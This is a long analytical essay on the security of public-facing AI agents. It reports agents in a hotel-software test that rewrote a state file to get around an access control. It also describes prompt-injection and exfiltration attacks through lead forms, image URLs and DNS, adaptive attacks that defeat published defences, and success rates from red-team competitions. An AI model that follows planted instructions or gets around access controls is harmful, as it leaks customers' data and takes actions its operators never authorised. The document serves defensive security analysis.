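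Meta did not give up on AI support agents. Isaac and Tan quote an internal decision "to leave all products on" and pause a single experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. Stone told them that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. He also said that automated support had increased by 30% the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts in the previous year. That figure is Meta's own, but people do need help recovering accounts. The CyberSec Guru, quoted by Krebs on Security, writes that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks.

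### Prompt injection or a missing check?

If Meta's account is right, nobody needed a prompt injection, because the assistant was doing its job when it passed on the requests for a password reset. Willison (2026) thinks the case "hardly even qualifies" as an injection and blames the decision to connect a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one step.

The Decoder disagrees and calls the case a prompt injection at its core, though it also repeats The CyberSec Guru's description of it as a confused deputy. "Confused deputy" fits better because Meta's assistant used its own permission on an email address that a stranger supplied, much as Hardy's compiler did with a customer's file name. But Meta has not published the assistant's instructions. If they required it to verify ownership first, the attackers' messages overrode them, which would support calling the case a prompt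 injection.

In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) expects that Meta has blocked this tactic, but argues that there are many others, that no one can block them as a class, and that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this application. His argument is strong wherever the model decides whether the requester owns the account, but weaker where ordinary software compares two email addresses, since no message to the chatbot can change the address on file.

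But many people who need account recovery have lost access to that address. If Meta requires a strict match, it rejects all of them and then has to weigh other evidence of who they are. If a language model weighs that evidence, Schneier's objection applies in full. Human staff would not necessarily do better. The Next Web asserts that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that people can also trick human support staff into giving away accounts.

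Stone's statement that the AI agent was not at fault may be accurate, but it is a narrow defence, because Meta gave an agent that anyone could talk to the ability to reset passwords, and the bug let anyone use it by asking. How operators can reliably check identity is a separate problem.

### Four attacks through public forms

The Instagram attackers had to talk to an agent, but in four attacks that security researchers disclosed between September 2025 and September 2026, the attacker only fills in a form on a company's website and waits. Companies use such forms to collect enquiries from possible customers, known as leads. Salesforce's version, Web-to-Lead, copies the visitor's text into the company's customer database. An AI agent may later process the new lead, either automatically or when an employee asks it to.

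The security firm Noma found the earliest of the four, ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. Another firm, Capsule Security, disclosed ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and PipeLeak in Agentforce in April 2026. Zenity found SalesBleed, also in Agentforce, and published it on 24 September 2026.

| Attack | Public input | Data reached | Way out | Vendor's response |
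|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce lead form | Customer and lead records | A web address on a domain that Salesforce still trusted after its registration had lapsed | Salesforce recovered the domain and restricted agents to approved addresses |
| ShareLeak | SharePoint form | Customer data in SharePoint lists | An email from the agent | Microsoft issued a fix in January 2026 |
| PipeLeak | Salesforce lead form | Lead records | An email from the agent | Salesforce treated it as a matter of configuration and recommended human approval |
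| SalesBleed | Salesforce lead form | Account records, including company names and deal sizes | Lookups of internet names | Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August 2026 |

ForcedLeak exploited the way web pages load images. Each image has a web address, which can include extra text. If an agent's answer includes an image whose address contains customer data, displaying the answer sends that data to whoever runs the server at that address. Salesforce had a list of trusted domains to prevent this, but one of them had expired. Researchers at Noma bought it for about five dollars, and the safeguard then treated their server as trusted.

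After ForcedLeak, Salesforce enforced its list of approved addresses for agents. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how SalesBleed got around that control using the domain name system (DNS), which computers query to find the server behind a name. The name in a query can contain data, and the query can reach a DNS server that the attacker runs, so the data may escape even if the computer never opens the page at that name. The victim did not have to click on anything, and the attacker never logged in to the company's Salesforce system. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and it was fixed in August.

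All three Salesforce attacks used the same kind of form to target the same customer database. Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak and SalesBleed by blocking a route for sending data out. Those fixes were worth making, since data that cannot leave is of little use to an attacker, but researchers then found another route, and PipeLeak used the agent's permitted email tool. Salesforce can hardly stop outside text from reaching the agent, because a lead form exists to take text from strangers. Zenity used its planted text to request company names and deal sizes, but points out that it could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. That included what other customers are paying, which an agent that processes new enquiries seldom needs to know.

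In ForcedLeak, the employee using the agent was entitled to see the records, so a check on the employee's rights would have passed. A filter on the employee's messages would have found nothing wrong, and the email comparison that Meta lacked would not have helped either.

All four are demonstrations by firms that sell protection for AI agents, and they show what an attacker could have taken rather than actual thefts. Salesforce and Microsoft both changed their products in response, which gives the findings some independent support. PipeLeak is the most open to argument. Salesforce argued that customers could set the agent to ask a person before sending email, and doing so would have made them safer, though with less automation.

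### The theft of the Drift tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of these companies connected Drift to their Salesforce databases so that it could record the conversations there. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one online service act inside another without a password.

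In August 2025 a group of hackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from the Salesforce databases of hundreds of companies. Google's threat researchers, who call the group UNC6395, dated the main campaign to between 8 and 18 August and estimated that it might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft's investigation traced the theft to the spring, when the intruders got into the company's GitHub account. From there they reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

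The attackers sent ordinary requests directly to Salesforce with valid tokens, and Salesforce fulfilled them. They never interacted with the model, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would have made no difference. Two-factor authentication would not have helped either, since a token stands in for a login that somebody has already completed.

A thief with the credential can use everything it opens, which is also how the shop estimated its agent's reach when a tool fails. Once the Drift token was stolen, only its permissions limited the thief, because any limits Drift's software had placed on the chat agent no longer applied.

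The attackers searched the exported data for passwords and access keys to other systems. One victim was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which kept customer support cases in Salesforce. Customers sometimes paste technical details into those cases. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all, though it had seen no sign that anyone had misused them. A support ticket that contains a working key has to be protected both because its contents are private and because someone who reads it could use the key to get into another system.

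Tenable and Palo Alto Networks, two of the security companies whose research on agents appears above, were among the victims, so the breach was not limited to careless firms. Each customer could limit what its token allowed, but could not control how Salesloft stored it. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, which cut off both the attackers and every legitimate customer. Until then, a company that had removed the chat box from its website but left the connection in place would have been just as exposed.

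## The argument for treating everything within reach as exposed to the public

Strangers got into Meta's and Salesloft's systems in different ways, but in both cases what they could take depended on what the agent or its credential could open. The exposure rule applies that observation to every public-facing agent. The case for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can put text before the agent.
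2. Text can bring the agent to use any capability it has.
3. Whatever the agent then does or learns can serve the person who wrote the text.
4. Therefore, whatever is within the agent's reach is in effect open to the public.

David C, who calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", comes close to this conclusion. He equates the impact of a prompt injection with the worst that could come of "giving an attacker direct access to those tools/APIs". (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) Mendhak likewise warns in *LLM output is malicious user input* that a chatbot gives its users almost direct access to the API behind it, so developers should check the model's output as strictly as if a malicious user had typed it.

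The argument is easiest to follow for the system prompt. In 2023 Willison advised developers to "treat your own internal prompts as effectively public data" and to stop spending time on hiding them. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, also says that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. It says attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the chatbot and watching what it refuses. The argument's premises hold almost fully here, because the model receives the prompt in every conversation and replies to whoever is asking. They are less certain for a customer database or a refund tool, which sits behind other software.

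### Can anyone put text before the agent?

Anything a public-facing agent can reach is, by definition, exposed to the public. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that agents on public channels are more exposed to untrusted input, while agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats. Requiring a login does little to reduce a public agent's exposure if anyone can open an account.

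Identifying text that might come from a stranger is harder. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a system for checking an agent's actions, assumes that an attacker may control every input the operator has not declared trusted. *AgentCap* (2026), a similar proposal, includes tool results and messages from other agents among the inputs an attacker may control. These assumptions are sensible because the attacks described so far arrived through a lead form and a support ticket as well as through chat.

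Operators can also be mistaken about which of their agents face the public. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a chatbot that the firm found on the open internet during a routine scan of a client's systems. It was a development version, and anyone who opened the site got an administrator's session. The client, which presumably had not thought of the chatbot as public-facing, took it down the day the report arrived.

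### Can text bring the agent to use any capability it has?

Prompt injection can certainly succeed, but an operator also needs to know how likely that is. Success rates differ greatly between models and between attacks. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) likewise says that training cannot guarantee protection against text an attacker has chosen to defeat it.

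Even a low success rate for attacks may not protect an operator for long. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through, and one who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. Willison made the same point about filters that work 95% of the time, noting that attackers look for the other 5% and share what they find.

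Real attempts are not independent. A trick that has failed once will often fail again, which helps the operator, but attackers also learn from each refusal. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack, and the operator may notice the early versions.

An operator cannot calculate the chance that an attacker will reach a database through a model. It can measure how often known attacks succeed, but the next attacker may write a better one. This makes it hard to argue that a database is not "in effect open to the public" because an attack would succeed only once in a million attempts. Banks accept a small chance that a thief will guess a PIN, but they can calculate that chance. If the PIN is four random digits and the thief gets three tries, it is 3 in 10,000, however clever the thief is.

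Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, assume that the attacker controls the agent completely and look for protections that hold anyway. This is a planning assumption, and an engineer who adopts it does not need to know p. The drawback is that the engineer may build, and customers may have to put up with, protections against attacks that would rarely have worked.

The claim that text can unlock *any* capability is less certain. Black Lantern's researcher spent an hour trying to inject instructions into the client's chatbot, and every attempt failed. The chatbot would not run commands on the server or reveal the server's settings. But it explained that it wrote database queries for other agents to run, and it listed the tables those agents could read. When the researcher asked for everything in a table of customers, the chatbot replied that the table was too large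 and offered the first 100 rows. He accepted and received the rows, which contained sensitive customer data.

Text alone gave access to the database, but in an hour of testing it did not give access to some of the chatbot's other capabilities. The operator had no reliable way to know in advance which capabilities would resist such requests. The request that worked was an ordinary one, since the chatbot's job was to fetch data. Black Lantern, which sells the kind of scan that found the chatbot, does not name the client, so outsiders cannot check its account.

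### Does the result serve the attacker?

This premise has clear exceptions. Suppose a company's agent reads complaint forms and sorts them into six folders. It sends no replies and has no other way to pass on what it reads. A stranger might get it to look in the customer table but would learn nothing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such cases in terms of sources and sinks. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

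Keeping the agent's reply from an attacker protects secrets, but it does not prevent harmful actions such as cancelling a rival's order. In a support chat, the attacker may also be the person making the request. The reply itself can then leak private data, and controls on tools do not necessarily cover it. *Kairos* does not address harm done through the agent's response alone, so an operator who used it would need another way to keep private data out of the reply.

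The premise also fails where an outside control checks the request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes choosing which tools an agent has from deciding whether it may make a particular call, with a particular amount and recipient. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose an agent's tools, but none checks each call against rules about amounts and recipients unless the developer adds that check. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may run further checks.

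Anything that a control outside the agent reliably blocks is beyond the agent's reach, so only what the agent can still do after those controls have run should be treated as exposed to the public.

This version is weaker, but the operator can act on it by asking, for each resource, what besides the model would stop a dishonest caller. *AgentCap* applies this principle by allowing an action only if it satisfies rules set outside the model. The protection is only as good as those rules, and the people who write them can get them wrong. Meta's system was supposed to compare two email addresses but failed to.

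### Two readings of "secured as if exposed"

People who accept the argument can still disagree about what it requires. On the public-only reading, the agent may reach only public data and tools that the operator would let any stranger use freely. On the direct-call reading, the agent may also reach private data and powerful tools, but each needs controls that would hold if strangers could call it directly instead of through the agent.

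A bank's website is exposed to the public, since anyone can send requests to its servers, and those servers give access to every customer's balance. The bank can do this because its software checks each request against the rights of the customer who has logged in. A stranger who asks for someone else's balance gets an error, however the request is worded.

Now suppose the bank adds an AI assistant. If the bank's software attaches the customer's identity to every request the assistant makes, and the assistant cannot change it, a customer who manipulates the assistant can get only what he could already get from the website. OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose system prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. That is a danger if only the prompt enforces the limit, but if the payment system enforces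 it, the bank could safely publish the figure.

Online banking therefore refutes the public-only reading as a general rule about exposed services. Defenders of that reading have to argue that agents are different. One real difference is that an assistant reads text from other people while it acts for an honest customer. Suppose a fraudster sends someone a small payment with instructions hidden in the reference line, and the recipient asks the assistant what the payment was for. If the assistant follows the hidden instructions and requests a transfer, the request passes the bank's check because it comes with the honest customer's login.

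Baig and colleagues express the extent of the damage in a short formula. If p is a requester and E(p) is the set of accounts p may use, one successful injection can reach

Reachable(p) = the records of every account in E(p),

even if p was working in only one of them. For a bank customer, E(p) may be two accounts. For an employee with access to the whole customer database, it is everyone. Controls that would stop a stranger calling directly protect other customers, but they do not protect the requester. A bank could deal with the fraudulent transfer by requiring the customer to confirm any new payee in its app, outside the conversation.

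Official advice falls between the two readings. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and in August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice. This is close to the public-only reading, and it would rule out order lookups if a home address counts as sensitive. But the joint guidance also warns against broad access to sensitive data, which implies that narrow access may be acceptable. CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency that co-wrote the guidance, included the warning about broad access in its announcement but left out the restriction to low-risk tasks.

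David C is closer to the direct-call reading. He wants designers to focus on safeguards that do not depend on a language model. If the remaining risk is too great for a system's security, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

### Five cases

The readings agree about some resources and disagree about those that matter most to a support agent.

| Resource | Public-only reading | Direct-call reading |
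|---|---|---|
| Public catalogue | The agent may read it | The agent may read it |
| One customer's order | Out of bounds | Allowed if the order system itself limits the lookup to the verified requester |
| Refund tool | Out of bounds | Allowed if the payment service itself establishes what the shop owes |
| Unpublished price list | Out of bounds | Out of bounds, though a service may give a verified buyer one price |
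| Internal network | Out of bounds | Allowed only if every machine on it checks its callers |

A shop doesn't need to hide the product descriptions in its public catalogue, but the agent's account still should not be able to edit them. The shop may also want to limit how many searches one visitor can trigger.

Under the public-only reading, the agent can't look up a customer's order, so it can't answer the most ordinary question a shop receives. The direct-call reading allows the lookup but rules out the shop's present tool, which returns any order whose number the agent supplies. A safer tool would take no order number and list only the logged-in customer's orders.

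Baig and colleagues tested this kind of change in hotel management software. Their test user had rights to three hotels and was working in one. In one version of the tool, the model named the hotel, and the server checked that the user had rights to it. When the user gave a plausible excuse for wanting another hotel's figures, the agents tried to fetch them in 26 of 41 trials, and the server returned them all 26 times. "Leak" is slightly too strong a word for this, since the user had rights to that hotel, but the result shows that the model decided which records to open. The shop's service account has rights to every order, so the same design there would let the model open any customer's orders.

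In another version, the tool had no field for a hotel, and no request for a different one got through it. The agents still obtained the other hotel's data in 12 of 56 trials with the same excuse. Some of them could run commands on the test machine, and they rewrote the file that recorded which hotel was in use. The researchers say their real product prevents this by taking the user's rights from a signed credential, which the test set-up did not do. The result shows that the information an outside control relies on must also be beyond the agent's reach.

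In the same experiment, when the researchers told the agents never to retrieve another hotel's data, none tried to in 33 trials with the plausible excuse. Fifteen of those trials used models that had also refused without the instruction. The other 18 used Claude Opus 5, which had complied every time without it. This result is somewhat reassuring for an operator, but 33 trials of one excuse are weak evidence that the instruction would work against an attacker who is free to try others.

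Limiting the main lookup may not be enough, because records link to other records. In the hotel database, a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record created by another hotel. For one type of link, this happened in 15.72% of rows. A tool that checked only the booking would have disclosed the other hotel's guest details. The shop would have the same problem if an order linked to an address book that several customers shared.

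The tool also needs a way to respond when a customer is allowed to see only part of what he asks for. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) warns that silently omitting the forbidden part produces a plausible but misleading answer, and recommends refusing, explaining what is missing or asking for a narrower request. When the customer is a stranger, the explanation can itself reveal private information. If a man asks for all orders sent to his address and the agent replies that it has left out two, he learns that someone else in the household has placed orders.

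The public-only reading also forbids a refund tool, because shops don't let members of the public issue their own refunds. Under the direct-call reading, the payment service has to check every refund. One control of this kind, Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It blocks any tool the operator has not listed, any recipient not on an approved list and any amount above a ceiling. It can also require a key that stops the agent from making the same payment twice.

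In one demonstration, a fixed output containing a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account replaced the output of a manipulated model. LangChain's ordinary code carried out the request, whereas ScopeGate blocked it. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. An earlier version had failed on one of these because the amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. Checking whether this value is greater than the ceiling returns false, so a rule that rejects only amounts above the ceiling lets it through. The final version accepts an amount only if it is an ordinary number within the permitted range. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both ScopeGate and the tests, and the payments were simulated.

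A ceiling on refunds would not satisfy the direct-call reading. If the payment service approved any refund up to $100, any stranger able to call it directly could collect $100. The service has to verify that the shop owes the money, for instance by checking that the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. For some claims no such record exists. When a customer writes that a mug arrived broken, a person or a model has to decide whether to believe her. If a language model decides, the refund does not meet the direct-call reading, however low the ceiling.

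Suppose the shop has a private list of the lowest prices it will accept from wholesale buyers. No requester has a right to see the list, so an access control would have nobody to let through, and under both readings, the agent should have no access to it. The shop could instead use ordinary software to show a verified buyer his own price for one product, which is allowed under the direct-call reading.

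Keeping the lowest price secret is harder when the agent haggles. The shop might store that price in separate software that only accepts or rejects offers, so that the model has no access to it. A buyer can still start low and raise his offer a dollar at a time until the software accepts. He then knows the lowest price to within a dollar, even though every control has worked. To keep the price secret, the shop also has to limit the number of offers.

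Some internal systems accept requests from any machine on the network because outsiders cannot reach them directly. A tool that fetches web pages can undo that protection, as one did in Unit 42's test assistant, and Mendhak warns that an attacker could use such a tool to fetch a cloud server's credentials from an internal address. The public-only reading forbids access to the whole network. The direct-call reading allows access only if every system on the network would be safe on the open internet, which few companies could claim.

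On either reading, the practical answer is to let the tool open only approved addresses. *Kairos* points out that this kind of isolation limits where an agent's actions can have effects, but not what the agent does with the access it keeps. If the order database is on the approved list, it needs its own checks.

### Rival positions and what would refute them

Several rival positions reject one or both readings. One limits the agent to the rights of the person it is serving. David C quotes a version in which an agent that processes a stranger's text drops to the stranger's privileges. This position conflicts with the public-only reading, since a customer has a right to see private details of his own order, but it is compatible with the direct-call reading and is probably the most natural way to meet it. The position would be much weaker if evidence showed that operators cannot reliably establish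 who the requester is or what he has a right to.

Another approach is to restrict combinations of access. Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, and regards any system with all three as vulnerable to data theft. An operator who removes either of the last two could leave private data within reach without a separate control on each resource, which neither reading allows. For a support chat, however, the trifecta and the public-only reading largely agree. The stranger's messages are untrusted content and the reply is a way to communicate externally, so the operator can only remove the private data. Willison grants that the trifecta covers only data theft, and he prefers a related rule, the Agents Rule of Two, which also counts the power to change things. These rules would need replacing if attackers regularly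 did serious harm through agents that followed them.

A more permissive position is to accept that strangers will sometimes manipulate the agent, and to limit the loss each time they succeed. OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps how much any one customer can receive. OpenAI recommends giving the agent the controls that a human in the same job should have. This position conflicts with both readings, because the business knowingly lets the agent make some payments that it would never let strangers make themselves. It is also vulnerable to repetition, since a script can open a thousand conversations with an agent overnight, giving fraudsters far more chances than they would get during a human worker's shift. If they could multiply small losses faster than operators noticed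 them, a cap per customer would not be enough.

The view that everything an agent can reach should be treated as public would be hard to defend if agents with access to private data, protected by checks outside the model, ran for years under attack and leaked no more than the same companies' ordinary websites. The argument for it would be stronger if agents kept finding ways around controls that stop ordinary users, as some did when they rewrote the file in the hotel test.

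The direct-call reading would be too strict if models came to refuse determined attackers as reliably as a password check does, and too lax if data kept leaking from systems in which every resource checked its callers correctly. The attacks through lead forms already suggest that it is too lax for agents that read strangers' text on behalf of employees with wide access. They are much weaker evidence against it for an agent that serves one customer at a time and can open only that customer's records.

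## How often attacks on agents succeed

The argument for the exposure rule assumes that text can get an agent to use any capability it has. Whether it can depends on how reliably models refuse. Researchers and competitors have tested this with about two million attacks. Success rates range from 0% to 100%, largely because the tests differ in who attacked, what the attackers knew and what the researchers counted.

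An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that work, or the share of attacked scenarios in which at least one attempt works. A scenario pairs a task for the agent with a harmful result that the attacker tries to bring about. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which a single attempt worked 3.1% of the time, while an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. An operator whose agent answers strangers all day needs the second kind of figure, measured over many more than 15 attempts.

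### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Designers often test prompt injection defences on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that would have gained if the defences had held up.

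The researchers' search attack works in rounds. A language model proposes variants of an attack, software tries them on the defended model and scores the results, and the next round starts from the best variants. In another version, the attacking model is trained on its successes and failures. The researchers also used the target's internal calculations to guide some attacks, and held an online contest where more than 500 people tried attacks by hand.

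Two of the defences only change the prompt. One marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against these two in as few as 1% of cases, but the search attack succeeded in more than 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with known attacks to 96% with the search attack. Of four filters designed to detect injections, three failed in more than 90% of cases and the fourth in 71%.

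A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, planted text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. The search attack still succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and in 95% when the attacker knew its design.

Unlike a stranger in a chat window, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, against the filters, saw a confidence score after every try. Each success came at the end of a long search, so a rate of 96% doesn't mean that 96 messages in 100 get through. Some of the 12 defences were built to stop users from getting harmful text out of a chatbot, which is a different problem, and the models behind them are now old.

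Nasr and colleagues' finding about how to test defences has held up better than their numbers. A low success rate for known attacks predicted almost nothing about how a defence would do against an attacker who had studied it. They conclude that no test can prove a defence robust, but they recommend filters as one layer because they are cheap to run and stop unsophisticated attackers. On a set of cases that both software and people tried, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

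### Two public competitions

Competitions test whole agents, including their tools, against many attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security firm Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers as sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios, competing for a share of $171,800 in prize money. They could write to the agent directly or plant text in material it would read. The organisers hid the models' names but let contestants see the agent's responses immediately.

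More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. The paper gives an average success rate of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, or 12.7% overall. Only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded, but the paper counts successes per user session, and a session presumably often held several attempts. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect attacks 36.8%. A shop that kept its agent from reading outside text would have avoided the indirect attacks, but a 4.2% success rate is still far too high for a refund tool.

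The organisers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attack was enough to produce 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attacks the share approached 100% for most models. The organisers chose attacks that had already worked, so the results show how an agent fares once good attacks are in circulation. That is a realistic worry for an agent that has been online for a year. All of these models are now outdated.

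*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses another Gray Swan competition, limited to indirect injection. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer, which lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those counted as successes because its answer revealed the action in the rest. The 16% is the relevant figure for an operator worried about wrongly issued refunds.

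The attackers knew more than most strangers would, because they saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text was inserted and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for a single-turn attack, in which neither side can follow up. But some of that knowledge is easy to get in practice. Tenable's travel agent listed all its actions for anyone who rephrased the question.

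The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 comes from about 12,000 attempts. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted, or 35%. Successes against every model rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated, so participants were still finding successful attacks when the contest ended. The researchers kept 44 of the successful attacks on Opus 4.5 for later tests, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An operator can't assume that its own set-up is unusual enough to stop attacks developed against other systems.

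### Scores for newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the indirect-injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Developers now also publish injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In the summer of 2026, the card for Claude Opus 5 reported how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test of indirect injection.

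| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison, although an outside firm devised the test. But a tenfold difference between two leading models is hard to explain by presentation alone, so the choice of model matters a good deal to an operator who relies even partly on the model to refuse malicious instructions. Schneier, who had judged chatbots too untrustworthy for account recovery, says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much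 better at blocking it in specific cases.

The improvement is clearest for agents that use a web browser. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That sample is too small to rule out a low rate of vulnerability. If 2.3% of scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still contain none of them one time in 20.

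Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also says that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in coding and computer-use tests run without Anthropic's production safeguards. In most injection tests, the user is honest and the document is hostile. A public-facing agent's user may be the attacker, so both results matter to its operator.

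OpenAI has published less. VentureBeat points out that the GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to services such as a mailbox. Tests of this kind had no predictive value in the study of 12 defences. But OpenAI does use adaptive attackers internally. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its browser agent. The attacking model can try an injection in a simulator, read how the agent reasoned about it and revise the attack before finalising it.

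The trained attacker found methods that OpenAI's human testers had missed, including some that led the agent through dozens of harmful steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but after reading a planted email, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and released the new version. The post gives no success rate before or after retraining, so an outsider can't tell how much it helped.

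### The hackmyclaw challenge

The most encouraging result for operators comes from an informal experiment. In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address, posted the address on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and invited readers to make the agent reveal a secret. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI assistants, and used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

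The secret was in a file that Fiu could read, so only the model's judgement kept the agent from revealing it. Irarrázaval protected the secret with 15 lines of instructions in the prompt. They told the agent never to reveal the file or any credentials, and never to change its own files, run code or send data to outside systems because of something in an email.

Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, reports that the agent received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders within three days. Nobody got the agent's secret. Some senders invented emergencies or compliance audits, one posed as an administrator, several wrote in French, Spanish or Italian, and one sent 20 variations in four minutes. Crude commands to ignore the instructions failed at once, while fake support tickets and appeals to authority came closer to working.

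By June the count had risen to 6,000 attempts, still without a leak, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026). The experiment had by then cost $500 in model fees, and the volume of mail had led Google to suspend the account temporarily.

Irarrázaval acknowledges that the test had limits. The agent gave attackers little information, since most of its replies were a single line. After a few hundred attacks it also began to skip emails as obvious injection attempts, and he had to restart it several times. He writes that with an unlimited budget he would have had it answer every email, because attackers learn something from each reply. Most people tried only once, and he considers a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous than someone who sends 20 versions at once. He also thinks a weaker model might well have leaked the secret.

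Around the 500th email, Fiu also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Everyone who emailed after that was dealing with an agent already alert to attacks. A shop's agent would have no such warning, since nearly all of its messages come from honest customers, and it can't skip odd-looking messages without failing some of those customers.

Willison says the result matches his own experience. He thinks that training models against injection has made these attacks much harder. But he still would not recommend a production system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts failed.

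Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 support his caution. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model can do almost perfectly in one test and poorly in another because reading email is a different task from operating a screen, and the attacks here were presumably better than those of a passing reader.

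### What 6,000 failures can establish

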